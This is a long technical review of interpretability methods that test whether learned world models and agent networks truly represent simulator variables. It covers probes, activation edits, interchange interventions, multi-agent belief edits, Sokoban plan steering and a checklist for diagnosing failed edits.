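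The usual measures of a model's quality can miss such errors. Vakalis also looked at five released sizes of TD-MPC2, a model that learns to predict rewards. All five had an error in predicted reward between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest had one of the lowest errors, but it predicted the runner's motion least accurately, and its performance on the task collapsed. All five sizes come from one training recipe and one task, so this result is more a warning than a general rule.

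### Training on two futures from one state

A simulator can supply effects for training as well as for testing. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save the complete state of the simulator and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. If z₁ and z₀ are the features of the two outcomes and ẑ₁ and ẑ₀ are the model's predictions, they add this term to the training loss:

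‖(ẑ₁ − ẑ₀) − (z₁ − z₀)‖².

In the runner example, the term penalizes the model for getting the sign of the push wrong. It does not penalize errors that both predictions share, so the ordinary prediction loss is still needed. For example, a model that predicts 6.0 and 5.9 gets the effect exactly right, although both speeds are too high by 1.

Resani and Shi compared this method with a control trained on the same data, with the two outcomes as separate examples. On a LeWorldModel network, the extra term reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% measured in the model's features and by 13.5% measured in physical quantities. The second figure is the better measure because each network learns its own features and can reduce its feature error by changing them. On three sets of robot manipulation tasks, the error under changed physics, such as different masses, fell by about 20%. Networks trained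 this way from the start predicted ordinary outcomes less accurately, but fine-tuning an existing network avoided this loss of accuracy.

Resani and Shi also tested whether a model learns the route by which an action produces its effects. They built an artificial system in which an action strikes one of four objects and the disturbance then spreads around a ring. Three other variables play no part in this but were correlated with the action during training. When the model had to choose a single place where the action enters, it chose one of these irrelevant variables in every test case. A loss on the action's effects didn't correct this, because the model's later steps could move the effect wherever the loss required. The model chose correctly, in 99.95% of cases, only when it was also trained on which object responded first. A model trained on the effects of actions can therefore compute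 them by a route that the simulator doesn't have.

Related methods differ in the futures they compare. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) replaces the recorded future with a simulated one under newly drawn actions, so that a model can't fit the data while ignoring the action. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) describes a model trained on the recorded action and an alternative, both run from a restored state. It presents this as, to its authors' knowledge, the first JEPA world model trained on alternatives that were actually carried out, although Do-JEPA already uses such an alternative as its reference action. All three methods require a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so they can't use ordinary video.

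### Video encoders and judgments of plausibility

Models trained on ordinary video have no simulator behind their training data, but researchers can still test them on simulated scenes. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph and colleagues (2026) examined V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two large encoders that turn video into features. They found a sharp transition in the middle layers, the "Physics Emergence Zone", after which probes could tell possible events from impossible ones and read the direction of motion, though less well toward the last layers. Probes could read quantities without a direction in earlier layers. The direction of motion was spread over many dimensions, and edits along a few of them did not control it well. The researchers take this as evidence against a compact physical state that the encoder reuses for different tasks.

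*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports successful steering of a related property in a smaller VideoMAE with 12 layers. It used IntPhys, a set of computer-rendered scenes in which, for instance, an object vanishes behind a screen or passes through another. A linear probe distinguished possible from impossible scenes best in layer 5, with 70.1% accuracy, but it was nearly as accurate in the first layer, with 69.8%. Alam then added the layer-5 probe's own direction to the activations. Adding enough of it raised the probe's estimated probability that a scene was impossible to 1, and subtracting enough lowered it to 0.

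The success follows mostly from arithmetic, because the same probe is used to make the edit and to measure its effect. A linear probe computes w·h + b, so adding α·w/‖w‖ to the hidden state h raises the probe's output by α‖w‖ for every video. The probe already classified about 75% of the test videos as impossible before the edit, and it classified all of them as impossible afterwards.

Alam also applied the edit to each layer separately. Editing any of layers 0 to 5 changed the probe's classifications, but editing layers 6 to 11 never did. Alam interprets this as evidence that the relevant representation is in the early and middle layers. But the probe reads layer 5, which edits to later layers cannot affect, so the result would be the same wherever the network used this information. The edits in layers 0 to 4 are slightly more informative because their effect had to pass through at least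 one more layer, but they would still need to be compared with edits in random directions.

To judge the edit by the simulator's outcome, one would have to edit a variable that the simulator has, such as the position of a ball behind a screen. "Impossible" isn't such a variable, and an object can break the rules by vanishing, jumping or passing through a wall, each of which leads to a different video. VideoMAE learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, so one could hide the frames in which the ball reappears, edit its position in the activations, and let the model's decoder fill in the missing frames. These could then be compared with the simulator's rendering of the same scene with the ball moved. Alam names decoding the edited activations into video as the next step.

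## Simulators that contain agents

In the Atari and control experiments, the actions came from outside the simulator, but an agent-based simulator generates them itself. It contains several decision-makers, or agents, and its state includes each agent's goals, beliefs and position. Board-game programs also have players, but the program that generated the Othello data picks legal moves at random, so its players have no goals.

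Let g be an agent's goal, b its belief about the other agent, o what it observes, and π its policy, the rule that picks an action. Each step then has three parts,

bₜ = u(bₜ₋₁, oₜ),  aₜ = π(g, bₜ, oₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, a′ₜ),

where u updates the belief, s is the physical state and a′ is the other agent's action. Both agents observe the new state. An edit to one agent's belief can therefore change its action, then what the other agent sees, and then what the other agent does.

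### Two agents at a doorway

Agents A and B want to go through a doorway that holds one agent at a time. At step 1, both stand next to it. A enters whenever it wants to go through. B waits if A is next to the doorway and B believes A wants to enter. If both try to enter at once, they bump into each other and stay where they are, and B learns what A wants. The table shows what happens after four edits at step 1.

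| Edit at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A enters, B waits | A leaves, B enters | B leaves |
| Position: A is three cells away | A comes closer, B enters | A comes closer, B leaves | A enters |
| Goal: A wants to go to the window | A walks away, B waits | A walks on, B enters | B leaves |
| Belief: B thinks A wants to go to the window | they bump | A enters, B waits | A leaves, B enters |
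| Policy: B no longer gives way | they bump | they bump | they bump |

The position edit changes B's next move because B can see where A is. B can't see A's goal, so after the goal edit it still waits at step 2 and enters only once A has walked off. A network that made B enter at step 2 would be wrong, even though B would enter then if it knew A's new goal.

After the belief edit, A gets through one step late, although the edit changed nothing about A. B corrects its belief after the bump, so the edited value should disappear, but in the two-object model, an edited velocity that disappeared on its own would have been a failure. The belief and policy edits have the same result at step 2 and can be distinguished only by the later steps.

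In ordinary runs, B is usually right about what A wants. A network could then predict well with a single variable, "A wants the doorway", that controls both agents. Changing this variable would make A walk away and B enter at step 2, which matches neither the goal edit nor the belief edit. To learn the difference between A's goal and B's belief about it, the network would need training runs in which B is mistaken.

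### Regenerating play after an edit

Suppose a researcher edits B's belief inside a network and then feeds the network the recorded frames of the original run. At step 2 the frame shows A in the doorway, as if the bump had never happened. This open-loop test can measure the change in B's next move, but not the delay that follows. In a closed-loop test, the edited network generates the rest of the interaction.

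The two kinds of test can give very different answers. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of language models play ten rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without a short non-binding message before each move, and measured how often a model switched its action between rounds. For a model called Granite, messages reduced switching by 73.5 percentage points over whole games. But when they kept the history of a game fixed and deleted only the partner's latest message, Granite's expected switching hardly changed. Most of the effect must have come from elsewhere, such as earlier messages and the play that followed them.

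They also edited activations in closed-loop play of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They took the average difference d between the hidden states after messages about mutual benefit and after messages about putting oneself first, scaled it to length 1, and removed that component whenever a model chose an action:

h′ = h − (h·d)d.

Removing this direction in layer 22 of a model called Qwen raised switching between the two actions from 6% to 70%. The model remained confident of each action as it alternated, so it wasn't choosing at random. Lorè and colleagues did not remove random directions for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to this one. The experiment shows that the edit affects behavior over a whole game, but no program specifies how often Qwen should switch without this direction, so there is no reference value for the size of the effect.

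### Editing a Sokoban player's plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) followed edits through whole episodes of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The recurrent network in the study learned to play by trial and error. In each of its three layers, the hidden state has 32 numbers for every square of the board. Linear probes on these numbers predict the direction from which the player will next step onto the square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction can be "never". Together, the predictions for all the squares form a plan.

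The researchers built 200 levels in which the player has a short and a long route, and 200 in which a box does. Without edits, the network takes the short route. To redirect it, they added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar length.

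| Layer | Player's route: probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though the rate varied widely between vectors. Perhaps any strong disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid that route. The clearest result therefore comes from boxes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded by the probes also changed after the edit.

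Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that a single edit lasts. The network keeps revising its plan. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps before playing, the probes predicted its later moves better. The Sokoban program determines only what each push does and has no variable for the plan, so the researchers had to label the probes' training data with what the network later did. They counted an edit as successful if the network followed the route they had chosen for it. Success is good evidence that the edited plan controls the network's moves, but no simulator supplies a counterfactual plan to compare with the network's.

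Similar edits to language-model agents have been less successful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes swapping in activations from runs in which the agent or its goal was somewhere else. Swapping a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts. Swapping all layers always did, but this is close to giving the model the other situation as input. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), adding a direction associated with an action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. However, the probe at that location measured how decided the model was, not which action it favored.

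### A coarse surrogate for a detailed simulator

When the simulator itself contains the agents, it can supply the missing reference. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, use causal abstraction to train a surrogate, a cheaper model that policymakers could use in place of a slow simulator. This reverses the usual roles. The simulator S is now the detailed model, and the learned surrogate Q is the coarse one. The map τ summarizes the simulator's agents, and ω turns an edit to the simulator into an edit to the surrogate. Dyer and colleagues fix τ in advance, then learn Q and ω together by minimizing

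average over edits I of D( τ(S[I]) ‖ Q[ω(I)] ),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They average over a chosen distribution of edits instead of taking the worst one, so that the surrogate is most accurate for the policies that matter most. The average still limits how common large errors can be. Since D is never negative, an average of 0.1 means that at most a tenth of the edits can have an error of 1 or more.

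The method was tested on a simulated epidemic. Each cell of a square grid is an agent that is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible agent with k infected neighbors becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. Infected agents recover at a fixed rate, and recovered agents become susceptible again at another fixed rate. A lockdown sets α to 0 for a few steps. These agents follow rules but have no goals or beliefs, so the experiment tests edits to a population but not edits to minds.

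The surrogate tracks how many agents are in each condition but not how they are arranged. Four infected agents in a 2 × 2 block have eight neighbors to infect, while four scattered ones have 16. The expected number of new infections is 8α in the first case and 16α in the second, so "infect four agents" isn't a well-defined edit to the totals. Dyer and colleagues instead infect each agent with a given probability, so the edit also specifies the distribution of arrangements.

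They trained each surrogate once on runs without lockdowns, which they call observational training, and once on a mixture of runs with and without lockdowns, which they call interventional training. An earlier version of the paper, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (2023), notes that these names are misleading, because both training sets fix the initial infections and the rates. Only a lockdown changes a rate during a run. The table gives the squared error on new runs. The number before each arrow is for training without lockdowns, and the number after it is for training on the mixture.

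| Surrogate | Test that includes lockdowns | Test without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 49.4 → 3.5 | 2.9 → 4.1 |
| Standard epidemic equations plus recurrent network | 18.5 → 3.4 | 2.5 → 3.6 |
| Standard epidemic equations alone | 22.4 → 8.2 | 4.4 → 18.4 |

A surrogate can thus predict ordinary epidemics well and still get the effect of a lockdown badly wrong. In the simulator, any lockdown led to fewer infections than no lockdown. In all five training runs without lockdowns in the data, the recurrent network failed to rank "no lockdown" as the worst option, and in one run it ranked it best. No surrogate trained on data with lockdowns ranked it best.

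Dyer and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on runs without lockdowns minor. I agree for the two surrogates with a recurrent network, but the error of the equations alone more than quadrupled. A model with few adjustable parts may be unable to fit runs both with and without lockdowns. The surrogates also ran only about three times faster than this simulator, so the practical benefit would have to come from replacing slower simulators.

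### Demonstrations with random actions

Recordings of skilled agents have a similar gap. If A and B always coordinate at the doorway, no recording shows what happens when both step forward. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, treats the agents' hidden intentions as a confounder, a common cause that makes their actions occur together. His remedy is to replace some of the actions with random ones. If π(a|s) is the skilled agent's probability of action a in state s, and ζ(a) is the probability under random choice, the recorded agent follows

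(1 − σ)·π(a|s) + σ·ζ(a),

independently of the other agents. Suppose σ = 0.3 and an agent at the doorway can go forward, wait or go back. A then goes forward with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and B, which would normally wait, with probability 0.1. They bump in 8% of these encounters, so a model can learn about bumping.

Ghosh trained world models on three tasks that require coordination. One of them, Giveway, resembles the doorway. Two agents start at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, so one has to pull into a recess. He tested the models on agents that behaved very differently from those in the recordings. The error fell as σ rose in all three tasks, by a factor of up to about 100 in one of them. An algorithm that infers which variables affect which also produced more accurate causal graphs. But among models trained with the same σ, those with more accurate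 graphs did not predict better, and a model without a graph did equally well on the same data. The varied actions seem to explain most of the improvement.

More randomness did not help when Ghosh rearranged the space. On three altered layouts, the median error was 1.9 times the model's error on its training layout at σ = 0.01, and 5.3 times at σ = 0.99. Part of this increase may come from smaller errors on the training layout, which are the baseline. Random actions can also destroy the cooperation that a model is supposed to learn, which Ghosh saw most clearly in Giveway. With σ = 0.9, A enters while B waits at the doorway in only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of encounters.

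These models receive the agents' actions as input, so they learn what happens when two agents both step forward but don't have to predict whether an agent will do so. They therefore need no variable for an agent's goal or belief.

### Swapping goals and beliefs in a learned simulator

Two studies come closer to the edits in the doorway example. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by interacting agents and found a separate part of the hidden state for each agent's belief. It then replaced one agent's belief with the belief from another sequence and compared the transformer's next-token prediction with the exact Bayesian prediction for that combination of beliefs. This is essentially an interchange intervention with a known correct answer. In the system shown, the swap removed about 98% of the discrepancy that an edit with no effect would have left.

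*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares edits to a model's inferred mental states with the same edits to a simulator's mental variables. Halfway along an agent's path, the researchers edited the desire or belief that the model had inferred and recorded which goals it then considered most likely. They also put the simulator's agent in the same edited mental state. The goal that this agent pursued was among the model's five most likely goals in 33–47% of cases, which is a loose match but clearly better than with shuffled goals. Edits to desires worked best. In one condition, editing the inferred belief so that the agent thought its goal was closed did not reliably make the model expect the agent to give up that goal.

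One of these scores covers the next token and the other covers a choice of goal, so neither includes the other agents' reactions. The doorway simulator could also be used to test those reactions. The training data would contain only what a camera records, so the recordings have to include clues about B's beliefs. For example, A could carry a colored flag that shows its goal, and B could see the flag only while facing A. If A changes the flag while B is facing away, B has a false belief about A's goal that a careful observer can infer.

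After training a network on such runs, researchers would use distributed alignment search to find separate parts of the hidden state for A's position, A's goal and B's belief. They would replace one of these parts with its value from another run and make the same change in the simulator. They would then let the network generate both agents' movements and compare them with the simulator's at every step. If the policies involve chance, the network and the simulator would both have to run many times to compare distributions rather than single paths. Swapping the belief is the most demanding test because the edited belief has to last until the bump and then disappear.

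The controls should include swaps between runs in which the variable has the same value, swaps of random parts of the same size, and edits to the part of the hidden state that the alignment leaves out. Méloux and colleagues include such edits in their causal abstraction error, which averages the mismatch over many interventions. On their ten systems, this average could stabilize with as few as 30 sampled interventions. A doorway test would probably need more, because the swaps that best distinguish goals from beliefs depend on rare runs in which B is mistaken.

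## Why a variable can be decoded but not edited

In several of the networks described so far, a probe reads a variable accurately, but no edit to the variable has the effect it would have in the simulator. There are at least six possible causes, only some of which are compatible with the network using the variable.

### The probe computes the variable itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may compute a variable that the network never computes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by training the same probe on random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, each word in the vocabulary gets one random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Since the network can't have learned these labels, the probe must learn them itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. In part-of-speech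 tagging, linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers that had similar accuracy on the real task.

Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control task, so the best probe for that task memorizes words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. Its probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

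A control for simulators should also account for time. Late in an Othello game, most squares are occupied, so a probe that detects only the move number can often be right. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's hidden state will succeed. Transplants succeed more often for states from early positions, so the control shuffles labels only among states from the same position. One could likewise shuffle board labels only among games at the same move.

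The simplest check is to train the same probe on the raw observations and on an untrained network. In Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues found that a probe with a hidden layer had scores within 0.03 of each other on trained and untrained networks, except in the version where discs vanish for several frames and a network has to keep track of their positions. In the other versions, the probe can apparently compute the positions itself from traces of the frames. Its high score is therefore not evidence that the network computes them, and the network may contain no position for an edit to change.

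### Nothing uses the information

Information can also remain in a network after the last layer that uses it, as the board state did in Othello networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows this in a 12-layer vision transformer. The network divides an image into square patches and computes a hidden state for each patch. It also computes a hidden state for the whole image, called CLS, and uses it to produce its answer. Huang and Chang trained the network to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did without error.

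Each swap used an image of two objects and a copy with one object removed. The network processed both images, and single hidden states were copied between the two runs, one layer at a time. Linear probes were also trained to read the number of objects.

| Hidden state | Layers | Probe accuracy | Does a swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | middle | low | yes |
| Patch with an object | final | over 90% | no |
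| CLS | middle | over 90% | no |
| CLS | final | over 90% | yes |

In the final layers, the count can be decoded from the object patches, but changing it there does not change the answer. A patch can affect the answer only if a later layer's attention carries information from it to CLS. After the last attention step, no more information can move from the patches to CLS, so a swap in the patches cannot change the answer.

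The middle layers show the opposite mismatch, where an edit changes the answer despite a low probe score. Huang and Chang took the object that appears in both images and copied its hidden state from the two-object run into the one-object run. The answer rose from 1 to 2, although the swap added no object. When the source image had three objects and the target had one, the same swap raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The copied state must therefore contain some information about the rest of the image, but not the exact count. A probe for the exact count would miss such a rough signal, so a low probe score doesn't show that an edit will fail.

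In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erase information such as the part of speech from BERT's activations and measure how its word predictions change, to test whether the network uses that information. They found that a property can be easy to decode without being important for the predictions. If the predictions don't change, however, the removal may have been incomplete.

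### Copies elsewhere restore the old value

Swapping CLS in the middle layers fails, although the probe can read the count there. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing information from the patches into CLS, which would replace the new count with the old one. The same thing happened when an edited Othello disc regained its original color one layer later, and when Rayworld edits faded as the network read from earlier, unedited frames.

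A network can also restore a value from one step to the next. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a recurrent network with 27 million parameters that solves Sudokus and mazes by revising its solution over 16 steps. It has a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H, each with 512 numbers per cell of the puzzle. With x for the encoded puzzle, the updates within each step are

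z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x),  z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).

The low-level update runs more often, and the network reads its answer from z_H. Without edits, the network filled in 81.8% of Sudoku cells correctly. Setting z_L to zero at a single step lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, perhaps because the network can rebuild z_L from z_H and the puzzle using the first equation. Setting z_L to zero at every step lowered accuracy by 19.3 points. Setting z_H to zero lowered it by 6.8 points at the first step and 26.0 at the last, when the network had no steps left to recover.

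Replacing a state with one from another puzzle can do much more damage than replacing it with zeros. In a separate Sudoku test, replacing z_H with another puzzle's z_H at the last step reduced accuracy by 66.7 points, from 78.3% to about 12%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine, or 11%, so the network had probably switched almost entirely to the other puzzle's solution. Replacing z_L at that step reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points.

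In mazes, the low-level state, z_L, is more important. The network normally finds a valid path in 92% of them. Replacing z_L with its value from another maze lowered this by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onward, whereas setting it to zero at one step never lowered it by more than 4.5 points. The network evidently recovers more easily from a missing state than from a misleading one, so testing only with zeros at single steps could make z_L seem unimportant.

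Editing several layers, positions or steps at once tests whether copies of the variable are the problem. If the combined edit works where a single edit fails, the network was restoring the old value from those copies.

### Reading and writing take different directions

The small network that stores two positions showed that changing a variable may require a different direction from reading it. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains how noise produces the same difference. The paper is for neuroscientists who decode mental states from brain recordings, but its mathematics also applies to a network's activations.

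One of their examples has two measurements, which we can treat as activations h₁ and h₂ in a network that tracks whether a disc moves left or right. On average, h₁ is −1.5 for left and 1.5 for right, while h₂ is 0 for both. Around these averages, h₁ has a variance of 1.02, h₂ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30.

The best linear probe computes h₁ + 2h₂. It gives more weight to h₂, which contains no information about the direction of motion, because h₂ cancels some of the noise in h₁. The noise variance falls from 1.02 to

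1.02 + 4·0.15 − 4·0.30 = 0.42.

To change "left" to "right", an edit has to raise the probe's output by 3. The smallest such edit is in the direction of the probe's weights, w = (1, 2), and adds 0.6 to h₁ and 1.2 to h₂. This moves the average "left" state from (−1.5, 0) to (−0.9, 1.2). The probe now outputs "right", but if the next layer uses only h₁, which remains negative, the network still predicts motion to the left. The edit has also moved h₂ about three standard deviations from its average.

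Haufe and colleagues convert the reading direction w into what they call an activation pattern,

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over all runs. If left and right are equally common, the variance of h₁ over all runs is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. This gives Σw = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0) and wᵀΣw = 2.67, so a = (1, 0). Adding 3a turns (−1.5, 0) into (1.5, 0), the average state for "right". Both edits raise the probe's output by 3, but only this one changes the network's prediction.

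Haufe and colleagues note that activation patterns generally differ from the pseudoinverse of the probe, which many probe-based edits use. But an activation pattern can also be the wrong direction to edit along, because it includes everything that varies with the variable in the data. If faster discs are usually smaller, an edit to speed along the pattern would also change size. In Rayworld, edits along the average shift in the hidden state failed too, so the difference between the pattern and the pseudoinverse can't fully explain the failures there.

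A probe may also combine features that the network uses with others that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to judge factual statements incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a hidden state as a sum of a few features chosen from 16,384. Removing 16 features that ranked high both for the probe and for their estimated influence on the answer flipped the answer in 13% of cases, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

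The gap between 13% and 6% is partly expected, because the researchers chose one group for its influence on the answer. The effect on the probe is more informative. Features that ranked high only for the probe shifted its reading about five times as much as the other group did. A large change in the probe's reading may therefore have little effect on the network's output, so researchers should judge an edit by the output. Tiwari and colleagues also got better results, flipping 17.6% of the answers, when they selected features by their activations as well as the probe's weights. This fits Haufe and colleagues' argument that weights alone are a poor guide.

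### The edit is incomplete or changes other variables

Even an edit in roughly the right direction may change the variable only partly, or may change other variables too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both problems in BERT. The model must choose a singular or plural verb for a sentence such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edit should change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without affecting that of "keys". Separate probes check the result, using different training data from the probes that guide the edit.

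Let P be the probabilities that the separate probe assigns to the target variable after the edit, and P* the probabilities it should assign. For the other variable, Q and Q′ are the probabilities before and after. The scores are

completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*),  selectivity = 1 − δ(Q, Q′)/m,

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and m is the largest distance possible from Q. (This selectivity is unrelated to that of Hewitt and Liang.) Suppose the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 for the subject after an edit that should make it plural. Completeness is then 0.8. If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, here about 0.73. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but poor completeness, so its reliability is low.

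The table shows the scores in BERT's last layer for four methods, each at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (sets a new value with linear probes) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (sets a new value with a non-linear probe's gradient) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (removes the value with linear probes) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removes the value from a small subspace) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

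The best editing method depends on the layer, so a comparison made in one layer may not hold in another. In the first nine of BERT's 12 layers, gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep.

The low completeness of the removal methods is a problem for amnesic probing, because a network that behaves normally after a removal may still be using what remains of the variable. Canby and colleagues add that the completeness score may be misleading, because the subject of every ordinary sentence has a grammatical number, so the separate probes were not trained on states without one.

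In their Sudoku and maze network, Rodrigues and Kang used linear probes to identify whether a digit breaks the rule for its row, column or box, with about 88% accuracy. Removing a probe's direction from the hidden state had small effects, similar to those of removing random directions, whereas swapping the whole state had reduced performance by more than 60 points. They conclude that the network doesn't particularly depend on the directions the probes found.

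That conclusion seems right for these directions, but it is less well supported for the variables. Removing one direction out of 512 may leave most of the information in place. Some of the probes may also have found very little. A probe for whether a Sudoku cell is correct scored 82.5% on z_H, but the network fills in about 82% of cells correctly, so always answering "correct" would do about as well. In mazes, where about 93% of the paths are valid, probes for path validity scored 95.7% on z_H and 92.1% on z_L. The full swap is a much larger change because it brings in a different puzzle. It shows that the state matters but doesn't show which variables the state contains. A sparse autoencoder didn't locate them either, since removing its 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features.

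A simulator's program lists all its variables, so one can check whether editing one variable in the network changed any of the others. These checks have to allow for time, because a new velocity should leave the position unchanged at the moment of the edit but change it one step later. Completeness and selectivity both depend on probes, so the network's output still has to be compared with the edited simulator's.

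### Prediction does not need the variable

A network may have nothing to edit if it can predict perfectly without the variable. It can do so without a token's color in standard-noflip Othello, and perhaps without a disc's position in Rayworld.

One can check for this cause in the simulator, before examining the network, by looking for training histories that differ only in the variable but lead to different observations. If there are none, training doesn't reward the network for keeping the variable separate. A more direct test is to change the task so that prediction needs the variable, train a new network and repeat the edit, as Brodjian and colleagues did when they hid the next viewpoint in Rayworld. Both tests concern what training requires, and a network may keep more than that, as Shai and colleagues' transformers did.

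### An order of checks

These causes suggest investigating a failed edit by first checking the probe, then testing whether the edited location affects the network's output at all, and only then looking for a better edit.

| Check | If the result is positive | If the result is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Does the probe score much better on the trained network than on raw inputs and an untrained network? | The probe isn't doing all the work. | The probe's score is no evidence that training produced the variable. |
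| Does swapping the full hidden state at one place change the output? | The network uses something there. | The variable's effect doesn't depend on this place alone. |
| Does a swap in a learned subspace work on new cases? | The variable can be set there, so the probe's directions were at fault. | The search found no suitable linear subspace of that size there. |
| Does editing several layers or positions at once work? | Copies had been restoring the old value. | Copies in the edited places don't explain the failure. |
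| Does an inverse map work? | The simulator's state can control the network, even if probes can't. | The map may be poor, or the network may lack the variable. |

For the full swap, the simulator should generate a source run that differs from the base run, as far as possible, only in the variable of interest. Otherwise the swap changes many things at once, as it did with the Sudokus. In an ordinary recurrent network, swapping the complete state is guaranteed to work, so only swapping part of it is informative.

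If editing along the probe's direction fails, the next step is to edit a subspace learned by distributed alignment search, which can find a direction for editing the variable that the probe misses. Even if that edit works, it still needs to be compared with ordinary runs, because it may act through a pathway the network does not normally use or push activations outside their normal range.

Editing many places at once makes restoration less likely but success less informative. Replacing every hidden state, for example, amounts to giving the network a different input. Removing places from a successful edit one at a time therefore helps to find the smallest set that still works.

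The inverse map comes last because it is the hardest to interpret. It may perform much of the network's computation itself, as it probably did in Rayworld, so it needs the same control: a network that predicts the observation directly from the simulator's state.

A single failed edit doesn't prove the variable is absent, because it tests only one place, time, strength and way of writing the value. In the standard Othello network, for example, a researcher who tried the inverse map only after layer 6 might have concluded that the network didn't represent the board. Further failures with different edits make it more plausible that the variable is absent, but they can't test every possible encoding.

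A stronger case that the variable is absent would describe what the network computes instead. For standard-noflip Othello, one candidate is the program that ignores color. To show that the network runs this program, researchers would have to find the program's variables in the network, such as which squares are occupied, and show that editing them changes the network's predicted legal moves in the same way it would change the program's.
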